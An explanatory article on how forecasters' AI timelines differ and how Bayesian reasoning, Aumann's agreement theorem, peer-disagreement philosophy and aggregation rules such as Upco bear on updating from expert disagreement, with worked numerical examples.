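# Bayesian updating on expert disagreement about AI timelines

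## What do forecasters disagree about when they give AI timelines?

An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Most people mean one of two levels. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches or beats skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Transformative AI is powerful enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Informed people give very different dates for both. In late 2026 some forecasters think AI that can do all white-collar work may well arrive within about a year, while the typical member of a large expert panel puts AGI around the middle of the century.

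How much people should adjust their own timelines in response to this spread of forecasts depends partly on what the forecasters disagree about, because two people who name different years may hardly disagree.

### A timeline is a distribution

Serious forecasters usually spread their probability over all the years in which an AI milestone might arrive, and leave some for the chance that it never does. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 50% likely, and the mode is the most likely year. An 80% interval runs from the year by which arrival has a 10% chance to the year by which it has a 90% chance, so the forecaster still sees a 20% chance that the milestone won't arrive within it.

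Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is probably the best-known advocate of short timelines. In early 2026 he forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His mode was 2028, his median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. He put only 27% on arrival by the end of 2028, even though he considered it the most likely year. Because AI this capable cannot arrive in the past but could arrive decades from now, the distribution rises steeply and then falls slowly, which makes the median later than the mode. He put 28% on arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on everything later. Someone who heard only the median of 2030 might plan only for the next term, although he put 65% on arrival outside it.

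*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story in which superhuman AI appears in 2027, and many readers took the title for a prediction. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. They therefore thought it more likely than not that 2027 would end without superhuman AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also distinguishes the mode from the median when he scores the scenario against events.

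### How evidence moves a timeline

Bayes' rule states how a probability should change when new evidence comes in. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to AGI before 2031, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then sees a new model's test result and judges it three times as probable if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Her odds become 3 to 4, or about 43%. A colleague who started at 2% (odds of 1 to 49) and uses the same Bayes factor moves to 3 to 49, or just under 6%.

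Both of them followed the rule, yet the gap between them grew from 18 percentage points to 37. So if people still disagree after seeing the same evidence, that doesn't prove that anybody reasoned badly. They may have had different starting points or judged the Bayes factor differently, which in practice they have to estimate.

Because other people's opinions can be evidence, forecasters separate two kinds of belief. An independent impression is what a person would believe from their own reasoning, before giving any weight to what others think. An all-things-considered view is what they believe afterwards. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, has a small example of moving from one to the other. The group's members noted that some company researchers they respect expected automated AI research sooner than they did themselves,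 and they gave this a little weight. They reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected full automation of coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do expect it must count at least slightly in its favour.

Forecasters can also defer to others when choosing the inputs to a forecast. In the summer of 2026, Kokotajlo had to estimate the doubling time of the speedup that programmers at AI companies get from AI tools. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested roughly three and a half months. He settled on five, partly because two researchers whose judgement he trusts thought the growth was slower. Forecasters seldom publish this kind of history with their dates, and a reader who averages the three men's forecasts will count some of the same opinions twice.

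### The spread in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey, since June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies, and policy specialists from NGOs (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take part. Superforecasters are people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Most of those in LEAP qualified by finishing a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

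The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's AGI forecast from April and May 2026. Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they would expect this if it happened at all. The median expert gave 80% for the first and 2050 for the second, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

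Those years are easy to misquote, because they leave out the worlds in which the panel never agrees. Putting the two answers together gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the even-odds year falls in the late 2050s. (This is rough arithmetic, since the median answer to one part and the median answer to the other may come from different people.)

Other forecasters have chosen different targets. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, includes the forecast of Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports a large 2023 survey of published AI researchers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) contains the AI Futures Project's new forecasts,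 issued on 10 November 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, have given their own median forecasts.

| Who | When | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that a commercial AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
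| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Metaculus users (80,000 Hours) | February 2026 | AI that meets four conditions, including general robotic ability | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Published AI researchers (Sarma and colleagues) | 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Median 2047 |
| Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval 2027 to after 2050 |
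| AI Futures Project authors (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | The same, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Ord | Early 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Erdil | By early 2026 | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

Part of this spread comes only from people answering at different times. The LEAP panelists gave their dates six months before the AI Futures Project's November forecast, and the researchers' survey is three years old.

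### Different definitions

The wording of a question can change forecasts a good deal. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave a median of 2047 for machines that beat people at every task, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Their median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues point out that the second target requires economic deployment as well as capability. That surely explains some of the gap, but 80,000 Hours still finds it puzzling, because an occupation is made up of tasks. Respondents may have pictured a world that keeps human priests whatever machines can do, or they may have answered without much thought.

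80,000 Hours argues that the definition in the Metaculus question is both too strict and too loose. An AI might do most office work for years and still fail the test, because robotics lags behind other abilities. But an AI might also pass without being able to hold down most remote jobs, since the four conditions don't require long stretches of independent work or new scientific insight.

Even within one group, "the timeline" can mean several dates. The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones, the first of which is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for it was mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone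 than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. In November all the project's authors thought this likely to arrive in 2027. They were far less sure about a higher milestone, AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. A newspaper could fairly report the date for any of these milestones as the group's date for "human-level AI".

Unstated conditions matter as much as the definition. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much, an assumption LEAP's question doesn't include. If governments stopped frontier development in 2027 for twenty years, the LEAP forecasters who had said 2035 would be wrong, whereas the forecast by Lifland and colleagues wouldn't apply because its assumption had failed.

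Some forecasts don't define what they predict. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, discusses the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, whose last prediction for the coming year reads only "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions every autumn, but Lee observes that it is hard to see how anyone could grade this one.

### Different parts of similar distributions

Forecasters can seem to disagree when they are emphasizing different parts of nearly the same probability distribution. Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, and his median is twelve years away. He could therefore sincerely tell one audience that AI might transform the world very soon and another that it will probably take more than a decade. People worried about catastrophe tend to say the first, because a 20% chance of something enormous deserves attention, while more conservative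 speakers tend to say the second.

The heads of AI companies and LEAP's experts disagree in a similar way, but by more. Murphy and colleagues report that company leaders predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029 and that most of the panel rejected such dates. Yet in 2025 the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world of 2030 would look most like the survey's "rapid" scenario, the one closest to what the leaders described. The average for a scenario in which AI stays near its current level was 28%. An expert with those probabilities disagrees with the leaders about what will probably happen but can't reasonably call their view absurd.

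### Real differences of belief

Forecasters still disagree a good deal after accounting for differences in definitions and quoting habits. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares forecasts from fourteen named sources and FutureSearch itself under one rough definition: AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. The medians are years apart, though FutureSearch concedes that the definition fits some of the forecasts only loosely. Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra provided a cleaner comparison in 2023, when all three forecast the year when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a lot, but their medians were far apart.

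The arguments of November 2026 show where such differences come from. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues give this as the biggest reason for their new forecast. After reading the same report, Mowshowitz put the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). The two views may be quite close as probabilities, even though they would seem opposed if stated only as "2027" and "not 2027".

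The disagreement with Naam (2026) is wider. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work than the influential forecasts imply, and that this gap has been growing. He therefore assigns a different Bayes factor to good benchmark results. If AI would do well on tidy, automatically marked tasks whether or not it could cope with messy ones, then its success on them is weak evidence about when AGI will come. The argument is serious, but it doesn't directly address the November forecast, because METR's estimate was about Anthropic and Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't released enough of it.

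Sarma and colleagues claim that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Language models did most of the drafting of their review, with RAND staff directing and checking, and in its summary the claim reads as an observation about the field more than a measurement. LEAP offers something closer to a measurement. Murphy and colleagues asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the famous Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%. It would be hard to blame a gap of that size on the meaning of "solve". (In October 2026 Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one the month before.)

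The same team also compared this kind of disagreement with each person's own uncertainty. The idea behind such a split is a standard identity in statistics:

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

If two forecasters have mean dates of 2035 and 2055, each with a standard deviation of ten years, the average individual variance is 100. Each mean lies ten years from their midpoint, so the variance between the forecasters is also 100, and individual uncertainty and disagreement each account for half of the total. Murphy and colleagues found nearly the same split in LEAP's first three waves, where uncertainty within individuals made up 49% of the variation and disagreement between them 51%. Their figure covers every question that let panelists express uncertainty, including questions on electricity use and drug discovery, so the split for AGI dates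 could well be different.

The later AGI answers suggest that individual forecasters are also very uncertain about AGI. The median expert's middle 50% spans 26 years, from 2039 to 2065, while the medians of experts and superforecasters differ by only three years. If LEAP's overall split also held for AGI, getting everyone to agree on where to centre their forecasts, without making anyone more certain, would narrow the combined distribution by only about 30%.

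## Must a forecaster move when equally informed people disagree?

Two forecasters who agree on what AGI means but still give different dates must each decide how far to move toward the other. In one idealised case, they must move until they agree. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people who start from the same beliefs cannot hold different probabilities for an event once those probabilities are common knowledge between them, even if they have seen different evidence.

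### A theorem about agreement

The theorem has three premises. The two people share a prior, which means they would give the same probabilities if they had the same information. They revise by Bayes' rule and report the results honestly. Their revised probabilities, or posteriors, are common knowledge: each knows the other's number, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

Suppose Nadia and Tom both start with a 20% chance of AGI by 2035, which is odds of 1 to 4. Nadia hears something from an engineer at an AI company that doubles her odds to 1 to 2, or 33%. Tom watches an AI agent fail at a simple office job, which halves his odds to 1 to 8, or 11%. They then tell each other these numbers and nothing else. Tom knows that Nadia began at 20%, so he can work out that she has seen something that doubles the odds. He doubles his own and is back at 1 to 4. Nadia halves hers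 and gets there too. Both now say 20%, although neither has learned what the other saw. (The sum assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, given whether AGI arrives by 2035.)

Averaging the two forecasts would have given 22%, which is close to the Bayesian answer. But if both forecasters had seen evidence that doubles the odds, both would have said 33%, and averaging would have left them there. Bayes' rule moves them both to 50%, because each now has two such pieces of evidence instead of one.

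The proof starts by supposing it is common knowledge that Nadia says 33% and Tom says 11%. Any private evidence Nadia might have, consistent with what she and Tom commonly know, must then lead her to 33%. Someone with the same prior who had only the common knowledge would average over those possibilities and also say 33%. The same argument applied to Tom shows that this person would say 11%. One prior and one body of information can't give two probabilities for the same event, so Nadia's and Tom's forecasts must match.

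Knowing each other's numbers isn't enough to make two forecasters agree, as a small example from Aumann shows. Suppose there are four equally likely worlds, and AGI arrives by 2035 in worlds 1 and 4. Nadia can tell only whether she is in the pair 1–2 or the pair 3–4, so she always says 50%. Tom can tell only whether he is in world 4. The true world is 1, so Tom says 33%. Nadia can work out that he will say this, and he knows that she always says 50%. They still differ because Tom can't rule out world 3, where Nadia wouldn't know whether he would say 33% or 100%.

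Tom now announces his estimate of 33%, which publicly rules out world 4. If the truth were world 3, Nadia would then know it and drop her estimate to zero. She instead repeats 50%, so Tom rules out world 3 and moves to 50%.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that repeated exchanges of probability estimates always end in agreement if the two people share a prior and can distinguish only finitely many situations. They also gave examples in which both sides repeat the same conflicting numbers for any chosen number of rounds and then suddenly agree. Occasionally the number they settle on differs from the one they would have reached by sharing their evidence directly. Almost always, though, a single step takes the pair to the answer their combined evidence supports.

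Forty years later, the same economists showed in *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis 2023) that any finite sequence of stated probabilities could be the start of a rational conversation, as long as nobody claims complete certainty without the other agreeing at once. So the transcript of a long argument between a 2030 forecaster and a 2050 forecaster isn't enough to prove that either is irrational. This is a fairly weak defence, since it shows only that some set of background facts would make sense of their stubbornness, and those facts might be very contrived.

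### What lasting disagreement implies

Real people don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly, but in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson reviewed the later mathematics and found that most of the conditions can be relaxed. They report that similar results hold for people who make logical mistakes, have limited time to calculate, or are only fairly sure that they have understood each other. If Nadia and Tom each see a small chance that the other is lying or confused, this can justify only a proportionately small difference between their numbers.

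They also describe a test for the problem. In a rational exchange, Nadia can't predict whether Tom's next number will be above or below the one she has just given. If she could, he would be failing to use the information in her number. AGI forecasters easily fail this test. Someone who announces a median of 2030 to a colleague who has always said 2050 can be nearly certain that the reply will be later than 2030.

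The common prior is the premise that can't be relaxed. Cowen and Hanson suspect that most people's priors include a belief, based on little evidence, that they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. Since people criticise this self-flattery in others, Cowen and Hanson call typical disagreements dishonest. By this they mean that people break the standards they profess, usually without noticing, not that they lie. Their conclusion is tentative and rests more on broad observations of how people argue than on any direct measurement of priors.

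### Which premises fail for AI timelines

Forecasters of AI don't share a prior. Some begin from centuries of economic growth, in which no technology has ever produced a sudden jump, and others begin from the rapid growth of computing power and AI abilities. Suppose Tom had started at 5% in the earlier example. His discouraging evidence would have lowered his estimate to just under 3%, and exchanging evidence with Nadia would then have returned him to 5% and her to 20%. After sharing all their evidence, they would still be 15 percentage points apart.

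Cowen and Hanson, however, discuss an argument that people should examine where their priors came from. If Tom thinks he could as easily have ended up with Nadia's prior, for reasons unrelated to when AGI will arrive, he has little reason to prefer his own. This argument applies well to AI forecasters. An economist who suspects that she would have much shorter timelines if she had taken a job at an AI company should probably trust her prior less.

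More evidence may not close the gap either. The economics paper *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* shows that if people are uncertain enough about how to interpret signals, two of them with different priors can watch the same endless series and never agree, and will expect this in advance. Benchmark scores seem to be hard to interpret in this way, as Naam's disagreement with the influential forecasts shows. Unlike the people in the paper's model, AI forecasters will eventually find out whether AGI arrived by a given year.

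Common knowledge fails because forecasters publish a number, perhaps revise it months later, and rarely keep exchanging estimates with anyone until the estimates stop changing. Nor can readers tell from the number how much evidence is behind it. A median of 2030 could come from a year of modelling or an afternoon of reading. Aumann makes the general point with a coin whose bias is unknown, where every bias is equally likely at first. Someone who has seen one toss land heads should put the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds, and so should someone who has seen three heads in four tosses. A listener who doesn't know how many tosses the other person saw can't tell how far to move their own estimate.

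Forecasters also don't always report their full posterior, which the theorem requires. Company leaders may have commercial reasons to sound confident, and some careful forecasters deliberately publish their independent impressions. Secrecy is less of an excuse than it seems, because an employee who can't describe an unreleased model can still state a probability, and anyone who trusts her can learn much of what she knows from it.

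The theorem therefore doesn't require real forecasters to agree. Aumann thought that heated disagreement between people who respect each other might be evidence against common priors, though not conclusive evidence, since these people may also suspect each other of systematic bias.

### How much weight a peer deserves

Philosophers have mostly discussed a simpler case, in which both people have the same evidence and still disagree. A person's epistemic peer is someone they consider as likely as themselves to be right about the question. In a standard example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out in their heads how much each owes for a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Nearly everyone thinks both should become much less confident, including the one who got it right.

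Adam Elga's equal weight view generalises this. Before the friends compare answers, each should think that if they disagree, the other is equally likely to be right. The disagreement gives neither of them a reason to change that estimate, so each should give the two answers equal weight. Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, defends the related idea that a peer's disagreement can require someone to revise a belief even if they assessed the evidence correctly, since being right helps little if they can't tell that they are.

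Thomas Kelly objects that giving peers' opinions equal weight ignores the original evidence. If the evidence supports 20%, but two peers misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%, they should settle on 80% under the equal weight view, and that result counts as reasonable. On Kelly's total evidence view, people should believe whatever is supported by everything they have, including both the original evidence and the fact that a peer read it differently. The correct answer may then be much closer to the estimate of the person who read the evidence well.

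To compare the two views, suppose Nadia and Tom are peers with the same evidence about AI timelines, but their medians are 2030 and 2050. The table fills in the rest of their forecasts with invented numbers and shows simple weighted averages of their probabilities. The three-quarters weight is only illustrative, because Kelly's view doesn't supply one.

| Chance that AGI arrives | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 | Median |
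|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia alone | 50% | 74% | 86% | 2030 |
| Tom alone | 10% | 30% | 50% | 2050 |
| Equal weight | 30% | 52% | 68% | About 2039 |
| Total evidence, if Nadia read the evidence better (three-quarters weight on her) | 40% | 63% | 77% | About 2034 |
| Total evidence, if Tom read it better (three-quarters weight on him) | 20% | 41% | 59% | About 2045 |

Kelly holds that both should adopt the same row, the one belonging to whoever read the evidence better. Each will probably think they did, so Nadia would move to 2034 and Tom to 2045. They would still be eleven years apart, each believing they had followed the theory. Kelly can fairly reply that he is describing what the evidence supports and never promised a way to detect it. But a forecaster needs something to act on, and when neither person has independent grounds to think they did better, equal weight seems the safer policy.

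Elga noticed that equal weight requires less than it appears to in many of the disputes people care about, because people who disagree on one such question usually disagree on related ones. In a dispute about abortion, for example, each side usually thinks the other is wrong about many related moral and factual questions, so neither would have counted the other as a peer on abortion to begin with. AI timelines look similar. Nadia and Tom probably also disagree about what benchmarks measure, whether AI can speed up AI research, how quickly businesses adopt new tools, and whether economic growth could ever reach 30% a year. If Nadia thinks Tom is wrong about all four, she may not regard him as a peer on timelines, and equal weight then doesn't require her to move halfway to his forecast.

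This describes how people behave pretty well, but it makes critics very easy to dismiss. Anyone with a consistent enough worldview could conclude that they have no peers outside it. Cowen and Hanson would also point out that who reasons better about AI is itself a factual question, so Nadia and Tom should combine their opinions on that too. The two could make some progress by looking at questions outside the bundle, such as forecasts both have made about matters already settled, if there are enough of them.

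### The dispute over modesty

In late 2017 two writers turned these ideas into opposing rules for everyday use. Gregory Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argued that people should give their own view no more weight than any one peer's, and should defer heavily to anyone better placed than themselves. His main argument concerns two peers, Adam and Beatrice, who have discussed a tree at length. Adam is 80% sure it's an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. A bystander who knows nothing about trees, but knows the two are equally reliable, should say 60%. Adam and Beatrice also know they are equally reliable, so Lewis thinks they should say 60% too.

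Adam might protest that he also has his reasons, such as the shape of the leaves. Lewis answers that those reasons already produced the 80%, so adding them to the average would count them twice. He accepts that plain averaging gives the wrong answer in some cases. For instance, if two people each see a different one of two coins and both say there is a 50% chance that both landed heads, each can infer that the other saw heads, since anyone who had seen tails would have said zero. Both should then move to 100%.

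He is sceptical of people who think they can tell when the experts are wrong. Even the admired contrarians he has watched seem to do better than chance but still be wrong more often than not. When one of them attacks a consensus, everybody, including the contrarian, should trust the consensus somewhat less but not switch sides. The contrarian can still work on the unpopular idea and argue for it, provided they keep it separate from their all-things-considered view.

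Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in a book published around the same time that modesty makes people throw away what they know about themselves. Someone can have real evidence that her methods are unusually good, even if a crackpot believes the same about his. Dreaming people often think they're awake. If everyone who thinks they're awake had to adopt the group's average chance of being asleep, a reader who is awake would have to put that chance at about one in three. Yudkowsky also denied that agreement theorems support modesty. He argued that ideal reasoners converge because each pursues their own best estimate, treating other people's opinions as one kind of evidence, without aiming for consensus.

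He does defer to particular people. He once heard a colleague's objections about a teaching project and overruled them, and she turned out to be right. After that, he was much slower to disagree with her, having learned that she was as good as he was at judging which of them was thinking more clearly. He said he would take general modesty seriously if the people who practised it started to outperform everyone else.

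One critic replied that forecasting tournaments already show something like this, because a careful combination of many forecasts beats almost every individual. Another answered that the same tournaments identify superforecasters, who have good reason to trust themselves over the average participant. Both are right, and both results fit either writer's theory, since Lewis also wants better forecasters to get more weight. The practical disagreement is about how often people can tell, without a scored record, that they are the exception. Yudkowsky's dreaming example doesn't help much with that, because a person who is awake has overwhelming evidence of it, whereas a forecaster with a 2030 median and one with a 2050 median can both explain sincerely and in detail why they see the matter more clearly.

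Modesty has its own difficulties with AI timelines, and Lewis admits several. The most awkward is that most philosophers who study disagreement reject views as strong as his, so a modest person should apparently give up modesty. He replies that modesty does not apply to itself, and concedes that this exemption is inelegant.

A more important problem in practice is that someone has to choose the experts. In the early 1940s, explosives specialists would have said that a bomb thousands of times more powerful was impossible, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said that one was coming. Deciding which group to believe required some understanding of physics. A modest person who asks about AGI must similarly choose among machine-learning researchers, economists, superforecasters and company staff, which is hard to do without having opinions about AI.

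### Broad timelines

Ord argued in early 2026 that the correct response to lasting disagreement among experts is a broad distribution, rather than short or long timelines, so a forecaster doesn't have to decide who is right. A forecaster who is confident in a narrow range of years must believe that peers outside that range have almost no chance of seeing things more clearly, although among peers this happens half the time. Many of these peers also come from other fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person can judge. Even adopting one leading forecaster's view would usually give a broad distribution, because the experts themselves are so uncertain. Ord suggests that mixing the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be a reasonable choice.

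The equal weight row in the table shows the effect, with 30% on AGI by 2030 and 32% on AGI after 2050 or never. Ord also warns against using the uncertainty to justify choosing a convenient date. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't act as though it won't erupt just because experts find that credible too.

His conclusion depends on why the experts disagree. When Nadia and Tom had different private evidence and a common prior, they could exchange numbers and reach a definite answer, sometimes with more confidence than either had before. Disagreement calls for a broad distribution when it comes from different priors or from mistakes that nobody can locate. Most disagreement about AGI is probably of this kind, since most forecasters have read much the same public evidence. But choosing a broad distribution doesn't settle where its median should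 be. The last two rows of the table are both broad, and their medians differ by eleven years.

In the comments on Ord's essay, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with much of it but thought most people should still concentrate on short timelines, partly because he expects work aimed at them to achieve more. He put about 25% on full automation of AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. In a footnote he explained that these numbers are close to his independent impression, which he usually publishes so that people don't defer to one another in a chain. Giving weight to other experts makes his distribution a little wider and his median a little later, and also raises his probability of very short timelines. He didn't think any of this made much difference, and he added that he can't fully separate his own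 view from other people's, because he formed it by talking to so many of them.

Greenblatt would have moved much more if he had given equal weight to the typical LEAP expert, who puts the chance of AGI by 2039 at only about 20%. Some of the gap between their forecasts comes from using different milestones, because AI could automate its own research years before it could do nearly every office job. The rest implies that Greenblatt doesn't consider most of the panel his peers on this question, and he may be right. Cotra has written that she now defers heavily on timelines to him and to engineers like him, because they understand the main arguments about as deeply as she does and have much more hands-on experience with frontier AI.

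## How does Bayes' rule turn another person's forecast into evidence?

Cotra has good reasons to listen to Greenblatt, but she still needs a way to decide how far to move her own forecast when he gives a number. Decision analysts have worked on that problem since at least the 1960s. In Winkler's *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*, a decision maker who knows little about some quantity asks several experts for their probability distributions and has to combine them into one distribution of her own. Morris's *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (1974) then presented the first theory of the problem fully consistent with the Bayesian view of probability. In this theory, the decision maker writes down what she knows about the expert and then uses Bayes' rule to update on whatever he tells her.

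Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, compare someone reconciling probability assessments to a surveyor who has to draw a consistent map from imperfect measurements. The human mind is the measuring instrument, and its readings may be biased or contradict one another. The surveyor can use a reading without fully believing it. She compares how probable the reading would be if the hill were 300 metres away with how probable it would be at 400 metres, and adjusts her estimate accordingly.

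### How probable was the report?

Suppose Nadia gives a 30% chance to AGI by 2035, or odds of 3 to 7. She asks an expert, who will answer either "likely" or "unlikely". From what she knows of him, she thinks he would say "likely" 60% of the time if AGI is going to arrive by then, and 30% of the time if it isn't. If he says "likely", the Bayes factor is 60 divided by 30, or 2, so her odds become 6 to 7 and her probability rises to 46%. If a second expert, just as good and with independent errors, also says "likely", her odds double again to 12 to 7, or 63%.

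Had the first expert said "unlikely", the Bayes factor would have been 40 divided by 70, and Nadia's probability would have dropped to about 20%. Before asking him, she thinks there is a 39% chance he will say "likely". The average of her two possible updated probabilities, weighted by their chances, is exactly the 30% she started with. She knows his answer will change her probability, but she can't expect it to raise or lower it on average.

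The expert's fame and fluency matter only if they affect those two percentages. If he would say "likely" 60% of the time whether or not AGI was coming by 2035, the Bayes factor is 1 and Nadia should stay at 30%. A founder raising money might be close to this. Suppose he would say "likely" 95% of the time if AGI is coming by 2035 and 90% of the time if it isn't. If he said "likely", Nadia's estimate should rise only from 30% to 31%, but if he said "unlikely", it should fall to 18%, because that answer is twice as probable if AGI isn't coming by 2035.

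The same logic applies to the AI Futures Project's forecast, which the group moved slightly toward the views of respected company researchers, who expected automated AI research sooner. AI companies employ so many researchers that some would probably expect early automation whether or not it was coming. We are therefore only slightly more likely to hear such forecasts if they are right than if they are wrong. Learning that most of these researchers had changed their minds in the same month would be stronger evidence.

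AGI forecasts may also have been insensitive to the truth more generally. Sarma and colleagues describe a limited dataset of old predictions in which forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were asked. A forecaster who would have said "about twenty years" in any decade gives almost no information about whether AGI is that close now.

An expert can be badly calibrated and still be useful. Lindley and colleagues imagine a meteorologist who gives a two-thirds chance of rain on days when it actually rains half the time. A listener who knows this can treat his forecast of two-thirds as one-half. If it rains on 20% of days in their city, the forecast should raise her probability of rain from 20% to 50%, which is a Bayes factor of 4. If it rains on half of all days there, she would learn nothing from the forecast, because her probability would already be 50%.

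### Combining people who share a prior

Nobody has a complete list of such percentages for everyone they might talk to. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) calculate that someone with two peers, who each assign probabilities to two yes-or-no questions in steps of 10%, would need probabilities for more than 300,000 possible situations. Someone who has just met a professor from a distant university can't have had earlier views about what that professor would say. Easwaran and colleagues conclude that people need a shortcut.

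Aumann's setting supplies one, because people who start from the same prior reveal the strength of their evidence when they state their odds. If the prior odds are P and one person's evidence has a Bayes factor of B, that person will report odds of P × B. A listener who knows P can divide by it and recover B. If the evidence of different people is independent, given whether AGI arrives, the listener can multiply all their Bayes factors together and apply them to the prior once. For n people this gives:

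combined odds = (product of the n people's odds) ÷ (prior odds)ⁿ⁻¹

Each person's odds already include the prior, so multiplying n sets of odds counts it n times. The division corrects this so that the prior counts only once. In the earlier example, Nadia and Tom started at odds of 1 to 4 and reported 1 to 2 and 1 to 8. Multiplying their reported odds gives 1/16, and dividing by the prior odds of 1/4 gives 1/4, or 20%, the same probability they reached by reasoning about each other. Nobody has to hear anyone else's evidence because, as *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) notes for a model of this kind, the prior and the forecasts together determine the answer.

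Easwaran and colleagues propose a rule they call Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". When two people give probabilities p and q, Upco tells both of them to move to:

pq ÷ (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

A listener can combine another person's forecast with their own by multiplying the two odds. This matches Bayes' rule if the listener assumes that the chance of the other person reporting a given probability is proportional to that probability if the event will happen, and to one minus that probability if it won't. A report of 90% is then nine times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't, so it multiplies the listener's odds by nine. A report of 50% is equally likely either way, so it changes nothing.

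Upco in this form is the shared-prior formula with a prior of 50%. Easwaran and colleagues also allow for a different "break-even point", the report that would leave a listener's probability unchanged. They imagine three friends in Southern California planning a day at the beach, who all know that it is sunny there 80% of the time. If all three say 80%, plain Upco raises their probability of sun to about 98%, although none of them has learned anything about that particular day. Setting the break-even point at 80% keeps them at 80% and makes the corrected rule identical to the shared-prior formula.

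Both versions can move people beyond the most extreme forecast in the group, which Easwaran and colleagues call synergy. They borrow an example from Christensen in which a doctor is 97% confident about the right dose of a drug, and an equally good colleague, working separately, is 96% confident in the same dose. Averaging would make the first doctor slightly less confident, even though her colleague agrees with her. Upco raises both to 99.9%, because two careful people are very unlikely to arrive at the same wrong dose. A weighted average cannot go beyond the most extreme forecast, which is a defect when people have separate evidence or check a calculation separately.

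A reader who knows only what everyone knows should usually adopt the forecast of a single well-informed forecaster. Suppose three people agree on 70%, then one of them learns more and moves to 80%. The other two have no evidence that he lacks, so they should also move to 80%. If two people instead each move to 80% on separate evidence, the third should move to 87%.

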